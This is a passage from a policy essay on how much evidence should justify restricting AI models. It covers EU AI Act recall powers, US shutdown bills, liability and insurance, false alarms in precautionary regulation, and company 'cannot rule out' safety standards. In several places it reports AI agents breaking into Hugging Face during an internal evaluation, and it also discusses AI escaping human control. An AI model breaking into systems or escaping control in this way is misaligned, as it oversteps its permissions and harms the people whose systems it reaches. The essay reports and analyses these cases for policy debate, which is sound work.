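The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. It lists restriction, withdrawal and recall separately, and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could request a recall on weaker evidence than it needs to request a better filter. A court would probably reject that reading,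 because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate and a recall is harsher than mitigation.

The article falls short of the SPS Agreement in a more serious way, because it doesn't oblige the Commission to seek further evidence after a withdrawal or to review the withdrawal by a set date.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission could enforce these rules against general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission still planned a "constructive dialogue" with providers, while researchers and campaigners urged it to use its powers early.

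The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act to request information from AI providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

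On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for Brussels to publicly mention a recall in connection with actual incidents.

By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by Stuart Russell, called for the Commission to escalate to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

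Starting with questions follows the Communication's advice fairly closely, since the Commission can hardly choose a proportionate measure before it knows what happened. The Commission may also be reluctant to provoke the United States. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after a fine against Google, so recalling a leading American model would have serious political consequences. Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission is being cautious or reluctant. But it has yet to show that it would use Article 93 on incomplete evidence, which is the situation the legal test was designed for.

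### Proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but several proposals would let officials stop a model.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, focuses on systems already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day.

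The bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so unless officials counted its predecessor's revenue, the shutdown power would seem not to cover the model in its first months on sale, when people know least about it. As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

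Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a power that would apply earlier. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

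In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of AI models, even his own company's, if tests show unacceptable risk. He compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government's power would cover only those dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism.

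His reasons are close to those behind the European test. In 2023 and 2024 he favoured only disclosure rules, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and an early law might have created paperwork without addressing the real dangers. He changed his mind after concluding from Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, that the danger to cybersecurity was no longer speculative. Critics can fairly object that a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than its smaller rivals can. The same objection applies to testing medicines, where most people accept the cost, and it is a reason to keep the threshold high enough to spare small developers.

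A right to go to court, as in the Senate draft, would protect a company against an arbitrary order. It wouldn't by itself make anyone collect more evidence after the order. Congress would have to add something like the last two conditions of Article 5.7 to require that.

### Do provisional measures stay provisional?

Critics of the legal test doubt that "temporary" restrictions are temporary in practice. The EU has banned beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones since the 1980s. After losing the 1998 WTO case, it reclassified its ban on five of the six hormones as provisional in 2003, while it sought more complete information. The ban was still in force more than twenty years later. In 2008 the Appellate Body overturned a ruling against the ban, but could not decide whether the EU had met the conditions of Article 5.7.

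The ban on the antibiotics in *Pfizer* was never lifted either. The Council had called it "an interim protective measure", which it could reconsider after further investigations, and from 2006 the EU prohibited all antibiotics as growth promoters. But evidence did arrive in this case. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2001 that after Denmark stopped using virginiamycin, resistance to it in one common type of gut bacteria from Danish chickens fell from about two-thirds of samples in 1997 to about one-third in 2000. That supported the suspected link between feeding animals the antibiotic and resistance in their bacteria, though it didn't show how many patients the ban had protected.

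A lasting restriction does not therefore prove that the review failed. Some provisional measures end quickly. Italy's data protection authority lifted its 2023 order against ChatGPT after about a month, once OpenAI had made changes. OpenAI could make those changes itself and wanted its Italian users back. Restrictions seem to end sooner when somebody has both the means and a reason to produce the missing evidence.

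The critics are right about officials' incentives. An official who lifts a restriction will get the blame if a disaster follows, but few people will notice the benefits lost by keeping it. A full ban also prevents the evidence that use would have produced. AI companies often replace their leading models within a year, so even a provisional six-month restriction on the hospital's model could take up most of its commercial life.

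An automatic expiry date, say after six months, would help, but it would also tempt a developer who expects bad results to run the tests slowly and wait. The Communication avoids this by tying the restriction to the state of knowledge instead of a fixed date, but the restriction can then continue indefinitely. A better rule might end the restriction on a set date unless the regulator publishes what it has learned and gives new reasons for an extension. Those reasons could include a developer's refusal to run a feasible test, but not the regulator's own failure to order it.

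The AI Act provides a weaker form of review. Under the text adopted in 2024, a country that imposes a provisional measure under Article 79 must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the law treats the measure as justified. This spares national authorities a long procedure, but a lack of objections from 26 other governments is poor evidence that a system is dangerous.

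### What a rule on market release leaves out

A power to block releases would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast, the break-in began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered it either, since the Act applies to systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing.

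European law has much the same gap. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before market release are generally outside the AI Act. However, the Act's recital 97 exempts models used purely for internal processes only if they don't affect outsiders' rights, and adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could cite that last statement against a company using a very capable model only for its own work. Its legal argument would be uncertain, because recitals do not bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, though courts use them to interpret the articles.

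In practice the Commission still has some leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models in the EU, so they have to take its questions about incidents seriously. A developer that kept its best model to itself and sold nothing in Europe would have much less to lose by ignoring them.

The gap matters for automated AI research as well as loss of control, since both are on Amodei's list of dangers. A model could help build more dangerous models faster while only the company's own staff are using it.

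Closing the gap by requiring permission for every internal test would be a mistake, since those tests provide the evidence for the legal test. American aviation law, which Amodei takes as his model, suggests a more sensible rule. Test pilots may fly an unproven aircraft before it carries passengers, but only over open water or thinly populated areas with light air traffic. Similarly, a developer could test a model's hacking skills without permission as long as the model has no way to reach the internet, but would need approval before connecting it or using it for work inside the company. A regulator would then have to know what happens on a company's own computers, which is harder to check than what the company sells.

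## The case for allowing deployment and correcting harm afterwards

The regulator could also let the company release the hospital's model next month without asking permission, and hold the company responsible for any harm afterwards. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls this approach "permissionless innovation". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he argues that the law should presume a new technology innocent until proven guilty.

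Thierer draws on the philosopher Max More, who devised the proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary one. Under More's principle, policymakers should protect people's freedom to innovate while planning for side effects. Anyone who proposes a restriction must justify it, counting the opportunities it would destroy as well as the harm it would prevent. Policymakers should also judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, so that a patient who dies of an undiagnosed disease counts as much as one who dies of a software error.

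Neither of them rejects every restriction. Thierer would keep the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he gives autonomous weapons as an example. Read literally, the "or" means that any one of these conditions is enough, so his exception would cover the hospital's model, because a misstated dose threatens a patient's life. He can't mean that, since he thinks the vast majority of AI systems shouldn't face such controls, but he doesn't explain how the conditions combine.

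### The cost of delay

Suppose that clerks working alone misstate a dose three times as often as the model does. A hospital writes about 25,000 letters in six months, so it should expect 2.5 wrong doses with the model and 7.5 without it. Across 200 hospitals, a six-month delay would mean about 1,000 extra wrong doses, and none of the affected patients would know that the model could have prevented the error.

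These unseen losses are Thierer's main objection to precaution. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin raise the same objection in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. They warn, for example, that a ban on self-driving vehicles could deprive the United States of $900 billion a year in savings from fewer crashes.

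Estimates of the losses from delay have the same weakness as forecasts of disaster, because nobody has observed what would have happened if the technology had arrived on time. Direct measurements are rare, though economists have studied programmers' output in Italy during the month when ChatGPT was unavailable there. Benefits that nobody has yet received are also speculative, which weakens Castro and McLaughlin's argument that "speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits".

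*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), an economics working paper from Lancaster University, treats blocking a good innovation and allowing a bad one alike, as mistakes whose expected costs the regulator should compare. Suppose blocking a harmless model costs society 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one costs 20. If there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of 0.4 and blocking it has an expected cost of 0.98, so the regulator should allow it. At 10%, the expected costs are 2 and 0.9, so the regulator should block it. The decision changes at a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. In the paper's own model, a middle range of cost ratios favours a "wait-and-monitor" policy, such as a trial of limited size and length.

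A regulator who compares losses in this way has to count the losses from delay. But supporters of release also have to say how bad the worst case is. If releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 10,000 units instead of 20, blocking becomes the better choice once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.01%.

### What only use can reveal

The company's trial had 200 clerks. If each wrote 50 letters, a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 letters had only about a 10% chance of appearing. In a year of normal use at 200 hospitals, it would occur about 100 times. A longer trial would make this mistake more likely to appear, but no trial would reveal what fraudsters might do with the model, because they would not be taking part.

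Thierer thinks designers learn mainly from watching their products fail, and that rules made in advance interrupt this learning. Those rules may guard against harms that would never have happened and miss others that nobody foresaw. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, also favours real-world experiments, where people tolerate errors that are "small and diverse" and commit to learning from them.

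That condition is hard to meet with AI. If 200 hospitals each bought different software, one bad program would injure patients in one hospital, and the other 199 could learn from it. When they all use the same model, its faults appear in every hospital at once. Someone also has to look for those faults. If no one compares the letters with the prescriptions, 100 wrong doses scattered over 200 hospitals will look like ordinary clerical errors.

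Learning through use is therefore a good reason to release a system if its failures are visible and survivable, but not if its first serious failure could be a disaster. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, since the hospitals may depend on the model by the time they understand its faults.

### Rules written too early

Bronwyn Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, applies Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty to AI regulation. Risk management requires officials to list what could go wrong and decide how to control it. This probably works for older kinds of AI, which follow rules that engineers wrote. But generative models can produce an endless variety of answers, and nobody fully understands them or the hospitals, markets and schools where people use them. Howell concludes that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could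 have foreseen. She accepts that some harm is inevitable and calls for rules about particular uses, along with ways to compensate people the systems harm.

Her argument explains how a strict rule can fail to serve its purpose. In 2013, Washington, D.C., began requiring a licensed driver in the front seat of every self-driving car. ITIF concedes that this might have been sensible for the technology of the time, but the same rule would prevent a blind passenger from riding alone in a car that no longer needed a driver. The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives another example. A law that classes all AI in insurance as "high-risk" covers both a program that refuses claims and one that only reads scanned forms.

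Lawmakers can correct such mistakes, but they often don't. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated, though some may not have needed it. Colorado did replace its general AI law of 2024 with a milder one based on notices in May 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. But Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, so the change may have been due more to political pressure than to the law being badly aimed.

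Howell's argument is convincing against detailed rules for every use of AI, but it doesn't by itself show that a regulator should allow a release. People who want to withhold AI also start from the premise that nobody knows what will happen, and they draw the opposite conclusion. To justify allowing a release, Howell also needs the premise that people can repair or compensate for most of what goes wrong.

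### Who can afford to ask permission

ITIF argues that having to prove safety in advance would keep small competitors out because the cost of testing weighs more heavily on them. If a required set of tests costs $5 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of that revenue, while a start-up with $5 million in the bank spends everything it has. ITIF says the EU's data protection law cut the market share of small online advertising firms by 30%. That law regulates personal data and doesn't require approval before release, so the figure is evidence about the burden of compliance in general.

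The argument that precautionary restrictions favor large companies is much weaker against a rule that covers only the few companies able to train the most powerful models. A high threshold, as in Amodei's proposed tests, would spare small developers. Correcting harm afterwards also favors large companies, because they can pay for lawyers and survive a lost lawsuit.

### The Trump administration's position

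The Trump administration wants as few binding rules on AI as possible, largely because of competition with China. In December 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that he presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China. In March 2026, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In September, Trump dismissed the push for regulation despite warnings from AI industry leaders and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, as saying that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium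 would make the United States lose its edge over China.

In practice the administration has been less consistent. In June it ordered restrictions on a model, and it has opposed a measure that helps people correct harm after release. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. It required no approval before release, and its heaviest duties applied to companies earning at least $500 million a year. The White House was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state senate. The administration may have objected mainly to a state writing the rules, but Congress hasn't created a national reporting duty instead.

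In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the Democratic majority elected in November to want heavy regulation and the president to threaten a veto. He sees this as an opportunity for a narrow law with a clear threshold for catastrophe and court review. The president's position is strong, since overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The kind of law Londoño wants would also improve on case-by-case orders like the one in June, because companies would know in advance what could trigger a restriction.

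### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose most restrictions on release. They think AI will probably spread slowly through society, as electricity did. But they accept that other informed people expect a superintelligence that might escape control, and that evidence is unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. They reject the usual way of handling such disagreements, which is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, because the probabilities are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

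They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the forecast behind them is wrong.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If AI may become an uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about models and their failures | Helps | Helps |
| Restricting powerful AI to a few companies | Concentrates power and creates shared weak points | May help governments keep watch |
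| Encouraging open-weight models | Gives defenders more tools and more choice | May make control harder |

Their preferred strategy is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from a harm, whoever causes it. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and practises working on paper can survive a cyberattack whether the attacker used an American AI model, a Chinese one or none.

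"AI as Normal Technology" divides resilience policies into four groups. The broadest protects institutions that help a society cope with any shock, such as a free press. The second builds the ability to respond, through research funding and technical experts in government. The third includes early warning systems, defences against known dangers, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The paper calls these three groups "no regret" policies because they are useful whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. The fourth group, which includes promoting competition and open-weight models, could backfire if superintelligence arrives. The paper recommends pursuing these policies cautiously and changing course if necessary. But a government can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so changing course on open-weight models may achieve little.

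In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan apply the idea to cyberattacks and biological attacks. Governments didn't restrict computers when worms began to spread through the early internet. Software companies responded by paying people to report faults, repairing their systems faster and testing them with automatic tools, some of which attackers could also download for free. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous substances, because an attacker needs materials and practical skill as well as information. They argue that restricting AI models delays wide access to similar abilities by at most a few months.

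A delay of a few months could still help if hospitals used it to repair their computers. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that earlier transitions hurt people, that many hospitals and schools have poor defences, and that governments have invested too little. The executive can impose a restriction with one decision, but resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. Their policy therefore depends on a kind of government competence that they find lacking.

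*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies, although it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right. The Hugging Face break-in is a more specific problem for their 2025 argument that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The break-in happened before any customer had decided whether to trust the model involved. Resilience would still have helped Hugging Face, but the gradual adoption they describe did not protect it.

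### Tools that act after harm

Liability, the duty to pay for damage one has caused, is the oldest of these tools. If the company must pay $200,000 in damages for each wrong dose and expects five a year at each hospital, it has a reason to spend up to $1 million a year per hospital on preventing them. The regulator doesn't need to know how to prevent wrong doses, because the company can use its own knowledge of the model.

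American courts have begun to apply liability to AI. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that people generally agree Section 230 doesn't protect companies whose models write the text themselves. Plaintiffs have sued AI companies for defamation and wrongful death, and one case has ended in a settlement.

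It is less clear who should pay. ITIF would hold the operator, here the hospital, responsible because it chooses how to use the system. That makes sense if the hospital lets the model send letters without anyone reading them first, but less so if the fault is in the model itself and the hospital can't inspect or repair it. Yet the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, so courts will probably have to divide responsibility case by case.

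Incident reporting lets hospitals learn from one another's mistakes, though it doesn't compensate anyone. Its usefulness depends on what companies must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the AI Act in light of its purpose.

Sector rules use the agencies that already supervise a field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that looks for diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina. ITIF prefers such agencies to a single regulator for all algorithms, because the same technique can be harmless in one field and dangerous in another. But the FDA reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, so anyone who supports sector rules accepts some control in advance.

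A recall removes or repairs a product after it has proved dangerous. Thierer argues that remedies such as agencies' recall powers, lawsuits and consumer protection law make prior approval unnecessary for most AI.

### When correction fails

All of these tools depend on somebody being able to find the harm, connect it to a company and make that company put it right. With serious AI harms, each of these steps could fail.

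A company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 million, because it can't lose more than its assets. Liability gives it no reason to spend more than $10 million on prevention, even though society would gain from spending up to $1 billion. Kolt (2024) argues more generally that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause.

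Other harms cannot be traced to individual victims. Suppose 1,000 patients a year used to return to hospital because they misunderstood their discharge letters, and the number rises to 1,100 with the model. The model has caused 100 extra returns, but the chance that it caused any one patient's return is only 100 in 1,100, or about 9%. If a court requires each patient to show that the model more likely than not caused their return, all 1,100 lose and the company pays nothing.

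Compensation also can't undo a death, and a large enough disaster might leave no court to award it. For such harms, liability is useful only if the threat of paying damages prevents them, and that threat is weakest when the damages would exceed the company's assets.

### Insurance, reporting and narrow prior rules

Supporters of deployment reply that compulsory insurance would leave some money for victims if the developer went bankrupt, and that an insurer that might have to pay has a reason to inspect the developer's work. Howell considers insurance a better way to deal with uncertainty than risk management. But insurers usually set premiums by estimating probabilities, and she argues that nobody can do this for generative AI. Knight thought that businesses could insure against measurable risks but not against true uncertainty. Insurers may respond by capping payouts or by excluding catastrophes,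 when victims would most need the money.

Nuclear power is a useful precedent for AI. In 1957, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped reactor operators' liability for accidents, partly because private insurers would not cover the whole possible loss. Operators must still carry insurance, but they need a licence before they can run a reactor. ITIF itself accepts that the precautionary principle makes sense for nuclear power.

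Mandatory reporting works better for harms that victims can't trace. No single patient can prove that a confusing letter came from a faulty model, but a regulator who sees return visits rise from 1,000 to 1,100 across many hospitals can investigate and order a correction. This requires that the regulator have figures from before the model's release and that the harm grow slowly enough for the correction to matter.

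Most supporters of this position accept narrow rules before release for harms that nobody can undo. Thierer's exception and Londoño's catastrophe threshold both allow such rules. This concession is sensible because it leaves ordinary products alone and covers only cases where correction would come too late. But the regulator has to find out which models belong in the exception. If a new model might be able to help build a biological weapon, someone must test it for that ability before the public gets it. Supporters can accept such tests for the most capable models and still let companies release everything else without prior approval, but they can no longer rely on public use to reveal the most serious dangers.

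## How much evidence of harm should be enough

Even people who would let companies release almost everything without permission accept that the most capable models need testing first. That leaves open which test results should stop a release. Economists usually answer with an expected-cost rule, under which a restriction is justified when the probability of harm (p) times the size of the harm (H) exceeds what society loses through the restriction (C).

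Suppose that withholding a model would cost $1 billion in lost benefits and that the feared disaster would cost $100 billion. Under the rule, a regulator should withhold the model if p is above 1%, because 1% of $100 billion is $1 billion. At 3%, the expected harm is $3 billion, so a regulator who is 97% sure that the model is harmless should still withhold it. At 0.5%, the expected harm is $500 million, so the regulator should allow the release.

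This calculation assumes that withholding the model prevents all of the harm. If it prevented only half, p would have to exceed 2%. Milder measures can be justified at a much lower p. A filter that costs $10 million and prevents half of the harm is worth having whenever p exceeds 0.02%. How much evidence is enough therefore depends on the measure it is meant to justify.

The rule gives no answer when p is unknown. If one competent expert puts it at 0.01% and another at 10%, the expected harm is either $10 million or $10 billion, and the $1 billion cost of withholding the model lies between them. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is about 5%, which favours withholding. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates are this far apart, is about 0.3%, which favours release.

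A regulator in this position may still be justified in seeking more evidence. Suppose a reliable test costs $100 million, including the delay it causes, and the probability p that the model is dangerous is 0.5%. Without the test, the regulator allows the model and the expected loss is $500 million. With the test, the expected loss is $105 million, which includes the cost of the test and the 0.5% chance of having to withhold the model. Even a test that misses one dangerous model in five would reduce the expected loss to about $204 million.

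But the reliable test is worth running only if p is above about 0.1%, so the regulator needs some reason to think the danger is more than conceivable. European judges set a similar minimum when they refused to accept a purely hypothetical risk as grounds for precaution.

### False alarms and missed harms

Wherever the regulator sets the threshold, it will cause some false alarms, which are restrictions on systems that would have done no harm, and some missed harms, which are damage from systems it should have restricted. Unless the test improves, the regulator can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other.

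If two of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, it will flag on average 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones. About five out of six restrictions will therefore be false alarms. Under the earlier cost assumptions, the restrictions cost $11.6 billion and prevent $180 billion of harm. If each dangerous model would do only $5 billion of damage, the same restrictions would prevent $9 billion of harm, less than they cost. The number of false alarms is therefore of little use in judging a policy without estimates of the cost of restricting a harmless model and of missing a dangerous one.

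A false alarm usually does less damage than a missed harm, because a regulator who discovers a false alarm can lift the restriction and stop the loss, whereas a missed harm may be permanent. But an unnecessary restriction looks the same as one that prevented a disaster, so the regulator may never discover the false alarm, and the difference is smaller than it seems.

### The record outside AI

Critics of the precautionary principle often claim that it constantly produces false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked this claim in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and compiled 88 health and environmental cases that somebody had called a false alarm. For each case they looked first for reviews by international scientific bodies, then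 national reviews, then individual studies.

A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%, on a scale borrowed from climate science) that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases reviewed turned out to be real risks. For another third, the evidence was still too uncertain or disputed to tell. In most of the others, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or the precaution had created a risk of its own. Four cases met the definition, all from the United States.

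| False alarm | What officials feared | What they did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | The disease would return and destroy much of the harvest | Arranged for extra corn | It returned but did much less damage |
| Swine flu, 1976 | A pandemic like the one of 1918 | Began vaccinating the whole population | No epidemic came |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Cancer in people who ate the sweetener | Required a warning label | The mechanism that causes cancer in rats does not seem to matter in humans |
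| Food irradiation, from the late 1960s | Harm to people who ate irradiated food | Withdrew an approval and held back new ones | International reviews found the food safe |

Only the last two were restrictions on a product. The vaccination programme was the most harmful of the four. By mid-December 1976, officials had received 107 reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was clearly more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew at the time.

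The review concludes that "fear of false positives is misplaced" and that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms. Its count of four false alarms in 88 cases doesn't establish this, because the cases were not a sample of precautionary regulations. They were cases critics had complained about, and a few critics supplied most of them. The review is good evidence that these critics called many things false alarms that were not, or had not yet proved to be. Measuring how often precaution goes wrong would require checking what became of every precautionary rule from some period. The agency's collections of missed harms have the same problem, since its editors chose the cases for being missed harms.

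The definition also favours precaution because it does not count a case with unsettled evidence as a false alarm, however weak the original suspicion was. If half of the unsettled third proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 19.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticised the earlier paper behind this review. He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but thought the criteria labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, Hansen and his co-authors sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measured value. Cox argued that researchers using such criteria could fail to find false alarms even where they exist.

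The Scientific Alliance calls the agency's report political in a critique published by Cambridge Network, and objects that the report lists the alleged link between the measles vaccine and autism as undecided. This objection is unfair to the chapter's discussion of the vaccine, which describes large studies that found no link and classifies the case as an alarm that regulators never acted on.

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, from the same volume, blames some of the resistance to precaution on scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. That standard makes sense in their own work, where a false finding can mislead colleagues for years. A regulator who applies it will miss more harms, and under the expected-cost rule, avoiding false findings may not justify missing those harms when H is large.

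### The "cannot rule out" standard

AI companies have begun to strengthen their safeguards when tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, a standard of evidence far below scientific proof. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, though only for dangers it has defined in advance.

Anthropic applied this standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. In one of its tests, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with help from Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with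 only the internet. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on whether someone could synthesise a virus like the one behind COVID: "basically, our modeling suggests that this might be possible." Anthropic released the model anyway, with filters that block weapons questions and better protection of the weights against theft.

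OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, its level for models with that capability. It too released the product, with extra monitoring and refusals.

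GPT-6 Astra was a more serious case. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", its highest level, in cybersecurity. The company's 2025 framework reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. It designated the model Critical on September 1, then began a release that limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

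In that case, OpenAI later confirmed what it had suspected, and the stronger controls were in place 25 days earlier than if it had waited for confirmation. But OpenAI made both judgments about its own model, so the episode is only modest evidence that the standard identifies the models that need stronger controls.

The standard's strictness depends on how well a company tests. With crude tests, an honest company can rule out almost nothing, while a careless one can treat every failure to find harm as proof of safety. A regulator who adopted the standard would have to specify which tests count, who runs them and how hard the testers must try.

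The standard also doesn't determine the remedy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was tightening its practices over Astra, Anthropic said the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. For Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the remedy was modest enough to justify on thin evidence. Keeping either product off the market because nobody could prove it harmless would have been much harder to defend.

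A company that sets its own standard can also change it. Obsolete points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic called the 2023 version outdated. A government that restricts someone else's model, as the United States did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, should have less freedom to revise its standard.

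### What a laboratory trial found

A direct test of the biological worry began about a month after Anthropic's decision. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models included Claude Opus 4 and ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured what novices could do if nothing blocked their questions.

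The comparison with the internet isolates marginal risk, the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Participants' main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy. They received goals but had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

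Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three steps, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

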